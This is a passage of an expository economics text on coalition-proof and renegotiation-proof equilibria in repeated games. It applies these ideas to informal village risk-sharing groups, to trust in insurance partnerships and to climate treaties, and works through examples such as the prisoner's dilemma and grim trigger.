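A perfect coalitional equilibrium (PCE) has to withstand every profitable joint deviation, even one that a member of the group would immediately abandon. Grim trigger fails this test because the pair would gain by moving from SS to EE for a period, even though each player would then prefer to shirk. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium ignores such deviations. Ali and Liu concede that PCE may give groups too much power by counting these deviations, and they combine the two ideas in a supplement to their paper.

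### A coalition-proof choice in every period

Take a plan for a repeated strategic game, and a history h. The plan already specifies what follows each action profile, so today's choice is a one-shot game in which player i's payoff from the profile a is

Wᵢ(a) = (1 − δ) vᵢ(a) + δ Uᵢ(h, a),

where Uᵢ(h, a) is i's continuation payoff after a. The plan is a perfect coalition-proof equilibrium (PCPE) if, after every history, it prescribes a CPNE of this game. The induction over smaller and smaller groups takes place within a single period, so it doesn't matter that the repeated game has no last one.

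Every PCE is a PCPE. In a PCE, no coalition can profit by jointly deviating from today's profile, so that profile is a strong equilibrium of today's game, and every strong equilibrium is a CPNE. Every PCPE is also subgame perfect, because every CPNE is a Nash equilibrium.

Grim trigger shows that a PCPE need not be a PCE. These are the payoffs in the current period's game, with continuation payoffs included:

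| Played today | When EE is due | When SS is due |
|---|---|---|
| EE | 2, 2 | 2(1 − δ), 2(1 − δ) |
| SE | 3(1 − δ), −(1 − δ) | 3(1 − δ), −(1 − δ) |
| ES | −(1 − δ), 3(1 − δ) | −(1 − δ), 3(1 − δ) |
| SS | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With two players, a CPNE is a Nash equilibrium such that no other Nash equilibrium is better for both.

- *When EE is due,* neither player gains by shirking alone if δ is at least 1/3, so EE is then a Nash equilibrium. The only other one is SS, which is worse for both players, so EE is a CPNE.
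- *When SS is due,* the future is the same whatever the players do, so today's game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with all payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ. SS is its only CPNE, because either player would betray a move to EE.

Grim trigger is therefore a PCPE exactly when δ is at least 1/3. Playing SS after every history is a PCPE at any δ, including those below 1/3, where the game has no PCE. In general, if the stage game has a CPNE, playing it after every history is a PCPE.

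Coalition-proofness still excludes some threats that subgame perfection allows. In the earlier game with actions C, G and B, the players get 4 each from CC, 3 each from GG and 1 each from BB, and a player who plays G against C gets 5. The threat of BB forever would sustain CC for any δ of at least 1/4. But this threat is not credible, because the pair would rather move from BB to GG, and neither player would then deviate alone. The threat of GG forever is credible, because if the pair moved from GG to CC, which both prefer, each player would then switch back to G. With this milder threat, CC requires a δ of at least 1/2.

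### Why patient players can sustain the same payoffs

Ali and Liu's Theorem 1* shows that ignoring some joint deviations makes almost no difference to how low a plan can push players' payoffs when players are patient. Both halves of their theorem about PCE also hold for PCPE: every PCPE gives each player at least the coalitional minmax, and sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above it.

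The second half follows because a PCE that gives the players such payoffs is also a PCPE. For the first half, suppose that a plan gives player i less than the coalitional minmax. By the earlier argument about PCE, the group of players aligned with i has a profitable one-period deviation after some history. We still need to show that this deviation is credible.

Ali and Liu prove in Lemma 14 that if all players have equivalent utilities, the CPNE are exactly the profiles that maximise their payoffs. The proof uses induction on the number of players. Take a profile that is best for everyone. If we fix some players' actions, the remaining players are still doing as well as they can, so by induction their actions are a CPNE of the smaller game. The profile is therefore self-enforcing, and since no other profile is better for anyone, it is a CPNE. A profile with lower payoffs is not a CPNE, because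 everyone would prefer the best profile, which is self-enforcing.

The lemma applies to the aligned group because its members' continuation payoffs rise and fall together, as their current payoffs do. A PCPE must prescribe the group's best actions given what the outsiders do, which contradicts the assumption that the group had a profitable deviation. For example, suppose both players get 1 at UL and 0 in every other cell. The pair's move from DR to UL is credible because a player who broke from it would lose as much as the other, so every PCPE prescribes UL, as every PCE does.

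The two sets of payoffs approach each other as δ approaches 1, but they need not become equal. In the prisoner's dilemma, a PCPE can give both players exactly 0, while a PCE can only give them payoffs close to 0.

### Betrayals today and agreements about tomorrow

PCPE has the same nestedness restriction as CPNE. Only members of the deviating group can upset the deviation, and they must do so in the same period. Outsiders can respond from the next period on, but only by following the plan.

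PCPE also keeps PCE's assumption that a group can't agree on its future actions. It discards some deviations that PCE counts but adds none, so a plan that two players could upset by taking turns to benefit may still satisfy PCPE. The assumption also affects which deviations look credible. In the SS phase of grim trigger, the move to EE isn't credible because the players will play SS afterwards whatever they do today, so they have no reason to keep their promise. If they could agree to restart the whole plan, with EE today and SS forever after any further cheating, neither would want to shirk when δ is at least 1/3, and the same move would be credible.

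To allow for such agreements, we have to let deviators make their own arrangement for the future and ask whether it would last. This brings back the difficulty that groups in an infinitely repeated game need not get smaller. Research on mutual insurance avoids this difficulty by assuming that deviators leave and never deal with the others again.

### Stable insurance groups

*Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements* (Genicot and Ray, 2003) studies villagers who help one another through bad harvests without enforceable contracts. In every period, each villager has a high income h with probability p and a low income ℓ otherwise, independently of everyone else. Nobody can store anything. All villagers have the same utility function u, and an extra unit of consumption is worth more when they have little. They would therefore like to pool their incomes, but those with high incomes may prefer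 to keep what they have and leave.

In the simplest version, a group of n people chooses a payment tₖ for each number k of members with high incomes. Each of those k members pays tₖ, and the others divide the total equally. Let v(t, n) be a member's expected payoff from this scheme. The definition of a stable group uses induction on size:

1. A person alone is stable and has an expected payoff of v*(1) = p u(h) + (1 − p) u(ℓ).
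2. Suppose that we know which groups smaller than n are stable, and the best payoff v*(s) that each stable size s can give its members. A scheme with some positive payments is stable for a group of n if, for every k from 1 to n − 1 and every stable size s ≤ k,

   (1 − δ) u(h − tₖ) + δ v(t, n) ≥ (1 − δ) u(h) + δ v*(s).

   The group is stable if it has such a scheme, and v*(n) is the payoff from the best one.

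The right side is a member's payoff from leaving with s − 1 others who also have high incomes. They keep their full incomes today and insure one another from then on. An unstable group poses no threat, because its members would break it up.

If people could leave only one at a time, larger groups would be easier to hold together, since a person who left would lose more insurance. When several can leave together, the stability of a small group can destroy that of a larger one. Genicot and Ray measure the need for insurance by

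θ = (u′(ℓ) − u′(h)) / u′(h),

where u′ is the value of a little extra consumption. At θ = 1, it is worth twice as much to someone with a low income as to someone with a high one. In one example, with δ = 0.83 and p = 0.4, they hold average income fixed and make incomes riskier:

| Need for insurance (θ) | Is a pair stable? | Is a group of three stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 or less | no | no |
| 0.72 | no | yes |
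| 0.91 | yes | yes |
| 1.64 | yes | no |
| 2.66 | yes | yes |

At 1.64, two lucky members of a group of three would rather insure each other than support the third, so greater risk can leave people with less insurance.

Genicot and Ray's main result is that, for any given δ and θ, stable groups can't exceed some finite size. Suppose there were infinitely many stable sizes. Additional members bring less and less extra insurance, so some stable size s would offer almost as much as any larger one. In a much larger stable group, whenever at least s members had high incomes, s of them could leave and lose almost nothing, so the group could ask them for only tiny payments. But in a very large group, at least s members nearly always have high incomes, so the group would hardly ever provide any real insurance. Its members would be little better off than people living alone, and s of them would gain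 by leaving, so the group would not be stable.

The loss can be large. In another example, ten people each have an income of 2 or 3. If people could leave only one at a time, all ten could insure one another and achieve 85% of the gain from sharing everything equally. If groups can leave, only pairs and groups of three are stable. A group of three achieves 38%, and if the ten split into three such groups with one person left over, the average across all ten is 34%.

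These schemes treat all members with high incomes alike, so they have to satisfy everyone who might leave. Using a scapegoat seems easier, since only one member of the group has to refuse to leave. Genicot and Ray give an example in which this works for a group of three. If one member has a high income, that member pays 0.33. If two do, a lottery selects one to pay 0.33 and the other pays 0.13. The member who pays 0.13 won't join the other in leaving, and the other won't leave alone. This makes the group stable, which it would not be with equal payments.

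Even so, the size of stable groups remains finite when payments can depend on history and differ between members. If the plan treats many people badly, they can leave together. Genicot and Ray show that the member with the kth lowest payoff must get at least the best average available to the largest stable group of k or fewer. The plan can therefore give only a few members less than they could arrange among themselves. A PCE can punish a scapegoat much more harshly, because the plan also controls what happens to the deviators afterwards.

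Stable groups can be larger when people are more patient. Equal sharing is stable in a group of any given size if δ is high enough, because a larger group always offers at least slightly more insurance than those who leave could provide for themselves. Genicot and Ray calculate the size limit when utility is quadratic and every group, including one that leaves, must share equally. If high and low incomes are equally likely, their condition allows at most 9 members at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99, however great the need for insurance.

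The definition excludes groups that combine leavers with outsiders. Genicot and Ray explain why this case is difficult with an example in which three people can form pairs. Person 1 might leave person 2 and make the same arrangement with person 3, which suggests that no pair is stable. But if no pair is stable, person 1 can't rely on person 3 either, and so has less reason to leave. Genicot and Ray suggest either treating one particular pair as stable or letting pairs break up at random, and they don't expect either change to alter their main results.

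### Does the threat of leaving together shape real insurance?

If the threat of members leaving together limits groups, it should affect how people's consumption responds to their incomes. Bold derives such an effect in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* (2009) by finding the best history-dependent arrangement for a stable group. To deter several households from leaving together, the arrangement only has to match one of the best divisions they could sustain among themselves. Any other division would leave at least one household no better off than if it stayed, so that household would refuse to leave.

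There are usually many such divisions, and the choice among them depends on the past. Consider two households with high incomes that are both on the point of leaving. If households can leave only separately, each must get what it would get alone, which depends on its current income and not on earlier events. If they can leave together, the arrangement can favour either one. The best arrangement favours the household that has given more in the past, because the prospect of this reward makes it willing to give more. Earlier consumption therefore helps predict current consumption even for households on the point of leaving.

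Bold tested whether a regression could detect this memory in data simulated from both models. Three households each had an income of 1.5 or 3 with equal probability, and δ was 0.85. Bold ran each simulation for 10,000 periods and repeated it 500 times with a little measurement error. The regression used only periods when households 1 and 2 were both on the point of leaving, about 1,600 per simulation. It regressed the ratio of their consumption on the previous period's ratio, their incomes and total income. The average coefficient on the previous ratio was 0.233 when households could leave together and −0.002 when they could leave only alone.

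So the test can distinguish the models when the data are accurate, but simulated data can't show which model describes real villages. Survey data may also be too inaccurate for this version of the test. Once the measurement error reached half the standard deviation of the ratio, the test detected memory about 80% of the time in data from the model that has none. A version based on how past consumption changes the effect of the other household's income gave false positives less often.

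*Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (Bold and Broer, 2021) uses panel data from rural Indian villages to examine whether consumption responds equally to good and bad years. In a large group whose members can leave only alone, consumption should respond more to good years, because a household whose income rises will leave unless it can consume more, while one whose income falls has many others to support it. In a group of two, however, one household's share can rise only if the other's falls, so increases and decreases mirror each other.

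In the data, households' responses were roughly symmetric. Bold and Broer (2015), a draft of the study, reports that the standard model could not match both this symmetry and the observed amount of insurance, because it produced symmetry only when it predicted full insurance against individual misfortunes. The model with group deviations matched both, and it predicted groups of only two to four households. One of the villages, Aurepalle, had 34 households in the data.

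This is better evidence than the simulations, but it is indirect. Bold and Broer chose people's patience and risk aversion to make each model fit the amount of insurance and the symmetry as closely as possible, so the fit is not an independent prediction, although the standard model failed to fit even when tuned the same way. The group sizes of two to four also come from the model, not the data. Small groups would make consumption more symmetric whatever kept them small. Genicot and Ray cite two studies, from the Philippines and Pakistan, that found people sharing risk in small groups and attributed this to the cost of maintaining more relationships.

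Comparing groups of different sizes would not easily settle the matter. *Group Size and the Efficiency of Informal Risk Sharing* (Fitzsimons, Malde and Vera-Hernández, 2017) shows that larger groups always provide better insurance if people can only leave alone, but may provide better or worse insurance if subgroups can leave.

### When deviators can start again elsewhere

Genicot and Ray's induction works because those who leave have fewer potential partners than the original group. In a large society, they may find new partners. For example, a worker who shirks and loses a job can look for a similar one at another firm. *Trust in Risk Sharing* (Cole, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) lets deviators try to restart the same arrangement they left. They succeed with probability π, which the paper interprets as the level of trust in society. If they fail, they never share risk again.

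In the general model, members of a large coalition can leave together and form one that is just as good. A simpler version with pairs shows the main effect. In every period, one partner has a high income h and the other a low income ℓ, with equal chances, and the richer partner pays the poorer one x. Let V(x) be the expected payoff from this arrangement, so that V(0) is the payoff from not sharing. The richer partner stays if

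(1 − δ)[u(h) − u(h − x)] ≤ δ(1 − π)[V(x) − V(0)].

The left side is the gain from keeping x today. The right side is the expected loss of future insurance, which shrinks as π rises. A transfer that satisfies this condition is a *social norm*, meaning that nobody wants to abandon it in the hope of finding the same arrangement elsewhere.

Trust helps people form partnerships but reduces the transfers they can sustain once they have formed one. Suppose that incomes are 3 and 1, utility is logarithmic and δ is 0.9. The partners can share equally, with x = 1, as long as π is at most about 0.69. At π = 0.8, the largest transfer they can sustain in every period is just under 0.6, and when π is above about 0.89 they can't sustain any.

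A pair may be able to improve on a social norm. At π = 0.8, suppose that every other pair transfers just under 0.6. A single pair could then share equally, because a partner who left would expect a worse deal elsewhere. But if every pair did the same, leaving would no longer mean a worse deal, and the richer partners would leave. Cole and colleagues define a *strong social norm* as one that no pair could improve on, given what the others do. They show that none exists when trust is too high, which in this example means a π above about 0.75. They regard this as a fault in the stronger test, not in the social norm. The pair's improvement isn't credible, because its members should expect their future partners to make the same improvement.

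They then look for the best social norm, allowing transfers to change over the course of a partnership. When trust is high, the best norm makes the beginning of every partnership worse. In the example, suppose that deviators can always start again, so π = 1. If new partners share nothing for their first four periods and share equally from then on, the richer partner has no reason to leave, because leaving would mean going through those four periods again. Newcomers benefit from greater trust only up to a point, beyond which the poor start cancels out the benefit of forming partnerships more easily.

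The delay deters people from leaving only if new partners go through with it. Any one pair would gain by skipping the four periods and sharing equally from the start, as long as other pairs did not do the same.

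## Renegotiation: when players can agree to drop a punishment

If a pair agrees to skip the four poor periods, it replaces the expected play with something both partners prefer. Perfect coalitional equilibrium doesn't allow such an agreement, because Ali and Liu assume that a group can change what its members do today but not the play that everyone expects from tomorrow on. The literature on renegotiation assumes the opposite, that after any history the players can jointly replace the continuation with a better one.

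Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object to grim trigger because playing SS forever hurts the innocent player as much as the cheat. If the players can talk, the threat fails because both want to drop the punishment, as with the threat of BB in the earlier two-period game.

### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin define two tests for games with two players.

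- A subgame perfect equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* (WRP) if none of its continuations gives both players strictly more than another of its continuations.
- A WRP equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* (SRP) if, in addition, no other WRP equilibrium gives both players strictly more than any of its continuations.

The weak test compares a plan's continuations only with each other. If the players would follow a continuation after one history, they can also switch to it after another. Grim trigger fails the test because it includes both EE forever and SS forever, and SS forever is worse for both players. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently proposed the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and called it internal consistency.

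A WRP equilibrium always exists, because a plan that repeats a Nash equilibrium of the stage game after every history has only one continuation. SS forever is therefore WRP, but grim trigger, which uses SS forever only as a threat, is not.

A punishment can survive renegotiation if somebody wants it to continue. Farrell and Maskin turn this into a condition on payoffs. Let u be a pair of feasible payoffs above the minmax, and let dᵢ(a) again be the most that player i can get today while the other player sticks to a. Patient players can get u in a WRP equilibrium if, for each player i, there is an action profile aⁱ such that

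dᵢ(aⁱ) < uᵢ and vⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ uⱼ,

where j is the other player. When player i cheats, the players choose aⁱ for a fixed number of periods and then return to the original path. By the first inequality, i can't escape the punishment by cheating again. By the second, j gets at least as much from punishing as from the original path, and so has no reason to call it off. With a weak first inequality, the condition is also necessary at any discount factor.

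Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), contain a short proof for payoffs that a single action profile can produce. The general case is harder. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof and corrected it under slightly stronger conditions in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2018).

Even with the condition, patient players in the prisoner's dilemma can get any payoffs that the folk theorem allows. To punish player 1, the players choose ES. Player 1 can then get at most 0, while player 2 gets 3, which is more than player 2 gets on any path that leaves player 1 above the minmax.

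In other games, the possibility of renegotiation rules out some divisions of profit. Suppose two firms with no costs choose quantities, and the price is 2 minus their total output. Together they can earn at most 1 per period. Without renegotiation, patient firms can divide this in any way that leaves both with something. Say they agree that firm 1 gets 0.05 and firm 2 gets 0.95. To hold firm 1 below 0.05 after it cheats, firm 2 must produce more than 1.55, which leaves firm 2 with less than 0.70. Both firms would rather return to the original division, so the threat would not deter firm 1. Farrell and Maskin calculate that each firm must get more than 1/9 of the joint profit under the weak test, and more than 1/4 under the strong one.

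### Comparing the tests with PCE

The table shows the results of all three tests for plans from earlier sections. The perturbed game is the version of the common-interest game in which UR gives player 1 a payoff of −ε and player 2 a payoff of ε.

| Plan | PCE? | WRP? | SRP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, one-period fines, δ = 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger, δ = 0.9 | no | no | no |
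| Prisoner's dilemma, SS forever, δ = 0.9 | no | yes | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma, twenty periods of SS before EE, with ten-period fines, δ = 0.9 | yes | no | no |
| Common-interest game, DR forever | no | yes | no |
| Perturbed game, 46 periods of DR before UL, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.95 | yes | no | no |

The one-period fine passes because the player who collects it does better than under EE. At δ = 0.9, the continuations give the two players payoffs of (2, 2), (1.7, 2.1) or (2.1, 1.7), and no switch from one to another helps both. All three are also efficient, so no other equilibrium can give both players more. As Farrell and Maskin report, Eric van Damme showed that renegotiation doesn't raise the patience needed for cooperation in this game.

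SS forever is WRP but not a PCE, and the plan with twenty wasted periods is a PCE but not WRP, so neither condition implies the other. The second plan is not WRP because both players would like to skip the wasted periods and go straight to the EE phase, a switch that PCE does not allow.

PCE and SRP differ most in the perturbed game. UL forever is WRP because UL is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and every other path gives both players less than 1. An SRP equilibrium must therefore prescribe UL after every history, however patient the players are, while PCE allows payoffs close to 0 when they are patient. Ali and Liu point out that both notions give UL if the players' interests are identical.

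### Which alternatives should count?

The weak test is too lenient if players can think of plans other than the one they are following, but the strong test may be too strict. Farrell and Maskin introduced the strong test because some WRP equilibria are not credible, yet it lets even those equilibria rule out others. Some games also have no SRP equilibrium, such as price competition between two firms that are patient enough.

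Ray shows that players can use the futures a WRP plan allows to build another plan they all prefer. Suppose that a stage game has Nash equilibria with payoffs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and another outcome that gives 8 to each player. Repeating either equilibrium forever is WRP, and neither is better for both players. But players who accept both as possible futures could also alternate between them and average about 1.5 each. So they could play the outcome that gives 8 to each today and alternate afterward, punishing anyone who deviates today by repeating the equilibrium that gives that player 1. At δ = 0.9, this plan gives each player more than 2.1, so both would prefer it to repeating either equilibrium.

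Several authors have looked for a test between the two extremes. Bernheim and Ray accept a set of equilibria even if another set contains something better for both players, provided that a chain of such comparisons leads back from the second set to the first. Such a set always exists. David Pearce allows some continuations to be better for both players than others. In his version, players reject a punishment only if they could sustain another plan whose worst continuation would be better for both. The loss from renegotiation then vanishes as δ approaches 1.

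Asheim (1991), in *Extending Renegotiation-Proofness To Infinite Horizon Games*, developed another version for games without a last period. Farrell and Maskin describe a related proposal that Asheim made in 1989, which lets either player insist at any time on returning to the original norm. This option can discourage renegotiation. In the SS phase of grim trigger, for instance, a player could pretend to agree to EE, shirk for a payoff of 3 and then insist on SS again. A partner who foresees this will refuse to renegotiate.

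### Renegotiation by some of the players

Farrell and Maskin's results extend to more than two players if every player has to agree to a change. Farrell and Maskin doubt this is the right requirement, since smaller groups could renegotiate too.

In the Roommates plan, the three continuations give Ann, Bella and Carol payoffs of (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The total is always 6, the most they can reach, so the three will never all agree to a change. But if any two could rewrite the plan for everyone, some pair would overturn each arrangement. When Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both prefer the continuation in which the two of them share permanently. The plan is a PCE because Bella and Carol can agree to share this month but can't stop Ann and Carol from sharing next month.

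Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study communities in which many partners punish a player who cheats one of them. They find that renegotiation does not weaken these punishments if everyone can see what happens. For players who can't observe one another's dealings, they define a form of renegotiation between pairs. This form also does not weaken the punishments when one principal deals with many agents who can talk to one another.

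### Can players change what they expect?

Farrell and Maskin's case for renegotiation begins with how players choose an equilibrium. The folk theorem allows a vast range of them, and most applications assume that players settle on a good outcome, presumably by talking. Ray asks, "what if we cannot turn off the conversation?" Players who could agree on a good plan at the start should be able to agree on another after someone has cheated.

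Ali and Liu's assumption is easier to accept if expectations come from custom rather than negotiation. It is also easier to accept for groups that leave somebody out. Bella and Carol can decide where they sleep this month, but they have no control over what Ann will expect or do next month. This defence doesn't work for a group that contains everyone, because there is nobody outside the group whose expectations matter.

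Renegotiation-proofness has the opposite weakness. It assumes players can agree on a whole new future, yet it allows SS forever, even though they would abandon SS for a period if they could trust each other to play EE. It allows this because every agreement in this literature must itself be an equilibrium, so that neither player has an incentive to break it. PCE does not require this of the deviating group's agreements. The two approaches therefore make different assumptions about trust within a group as well as about the group's influence on the future.

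One could model the negotiation as part of the game. The outcomes the players can reach would then depend on what happens if they fail to agree.

### Play after a failed negotiation

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013), two players negotiate at the beginning of every period and can pay each other. If talks fail, they may play inefficiently until they negotiate again, as when workers strike. Their play after a failure can depend on earlier conduct but not on how the talks broke down. When they agree, they choose the highest total payoff they can sustain and divide the gain from agreeing according to their bargaining power. For every discount factor, such an equilibrium exists, and all such equilibria have the same total payoff.

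In the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining makes punishments milder. Suppose the players have equal bargaining power and choose EE whenever they agree, for a total of 4. Let z be the lowest payoff that player 1 can get at the start of a period. The harshest plan prescribes ES if talks fail, followed by a continuation just good enough to make player 1 comply. Player 1 could instead shirk for 0 today and get z from tomorrow on, so failed talks leave player 1 with δz. They also reduce today's total from 4 to 2. By agreeing, the players avoid this loss, which has a weight of 1 − δ, and player 1 gets half of the saving:

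z = δz + (1 − δ), so z = 1.

A player who cheats on EE therefore gets 3 today and 1 from then on. Cooperation requires 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2, compared with δ ≥ 1/3 when players cannot bargain. The threat to play ES still helps, although the players never carry it out.

In *Contestable Norms*, Safronov and Strulovici (2018) let one of two players propose, from time to time, any equilibrium for the rest of the game. They play it if the other player accepts. After a refusal, what happens next can depend on who made the proposal, so the existing norm can punish the proposer and reward the player who refused.

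Suppose that patient players in the prisoner's dilemma get only 0.5 each, and player 1 considers proposing EE forever, which would give player 2 a payoff of 2. If player 2 refuses, the norm may prescribe a continuation in which player 2 gets nearly 8/3 and player 1 barely more than 0. Player 2 would therefore refuse, so player 1 never makes the proposal. The inefficient norm survives even though both players would be better off with EE and are free to propose it.

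This works only if the players disagree about which outcome is best. Let wᵢ be player i's payoff in the outcome that the other player likes best, among those that give nobody less than the minmax. Player i can always propose that outcome, and the other has nothing to gain by refusing. Safronov and Strulovici show that a norm among patient players must therefore give player i at least

mᵢ + (wᵢ − mᵢ) · q/(2 + q),

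where mᵢ is the minmax payoff and q is the average number of chances to make a proposal in 1/(1 − δ) periods. Conversely, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above wᵢ for both players, however large q is.

In the prisoner's dilemma, wᵢ is 0, so the bound is no stricter than the minmax. In the perturbed game, both players like UL best, and wᵢ is 1. Each player must get at least 0.5 when q is 2, and at least 0.9 when q is 18. The disagreement of size ε allows a PCE to push both payoffs close to 0, but it has no such effect here because it concerns only outcomes that both players like less than UL.

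Payments, however, weaken players' protection in both theories. In the common-interest game, player 2's favorite outcome is then UL with player 1 handing over the whole payoff of 1. This lowers w₁ to 0, and w₂ falls in the same way, so very inefficient norms become possible. Players can fine anyone who suggests a change and reward whoever rejects it.

Miller and Watson's assumption excludes these fines because it doesn't allow players to treat a proposer differently from someone who rejects a proposal. Their assumption seems reasonable for business partners who are used to bargaining. Safronov and Strulovici's assumption fits customs that people cannot question without losing standing. Safronov and Strulovici's results also depend on how often people can propose changes. If players get a chance to propose with a fixed probability in every period, there may be no contestable norm as δ approaches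 1, because players can renegotiate a punishment before the deviator has lost enough.

### A coalition that keeps renegotiating

Miller and Watson return to groups that exclude some players in a preliminary paper on the programme of the 2026 American Economic Association meeting, *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*. In each period, a fixed coalition of insiders gets a chance to negotiate with probability ρ. Everyone can then make payments, choose actions and make further payments, all in public. An agreement among the insiders sets the expectations of all players, including outsiders, as long as no single player gains by deviating. Ali and Liu do not allow groups to set expectations in this way.

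The main condition adapts the weak test to the coalition. When the insiders can negotiate, they must not all strictly prefer an alternative equilibrium that leads, from the next period on, to continuations the current plan already uses. Miller and Watson prove that, under this condition, each outsider's payoff from a negotiation onward is the same after every history, so promises to outsiders last only until the next negotiation.

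To see why, suppose that an outsider would get 5 after behaving well and 3 after behaving badly. After good behaviour, the insiders could demand a payment worth 2 and threaten to switch to the bad continuation if the outsider refused. The outsider would pay and the insiders could share the money, so they would never honour the promise of 5. The result also holds without such extortion if each player's payoff is strictly concave in the actions and the temptation to deviate grows at an increasing rate. The insiders could then gain by replacing two different treatments of the outsiders with their average.

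Insiders can still reward and punish one another over the long term, because a change that hurts a member needs that member's consent. The threat of this punishment also makes insiders keep their promises to pay outsiders at the end of a period.

Miller and Watson apply the model to climate treaties. Each country benefits from everyone's efforts to cut emissions, and its cost rises with the square of its own effort. In an example with three identical countries, two form the coalition and negotiate in every period. A country acting alone would choose an effort of 1/2. If δ is at least 3/4, the coalition members choose 1 each and pay the third country to choose 3/2.

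Miller and Watson state that insiders do better than an otherwise identical outsider, but this does not hold in their example when the countries are patient. The total effort of 3.5 benefits each country by 3.5. The outsider bears an effort cost of 2.25 and receives a payment of 1 from the insiders, so it ends up with 2.25. Each insider bears an effort cost of 1 and pays 0.5, half of the payment to the outsider, so it ends up with 2.
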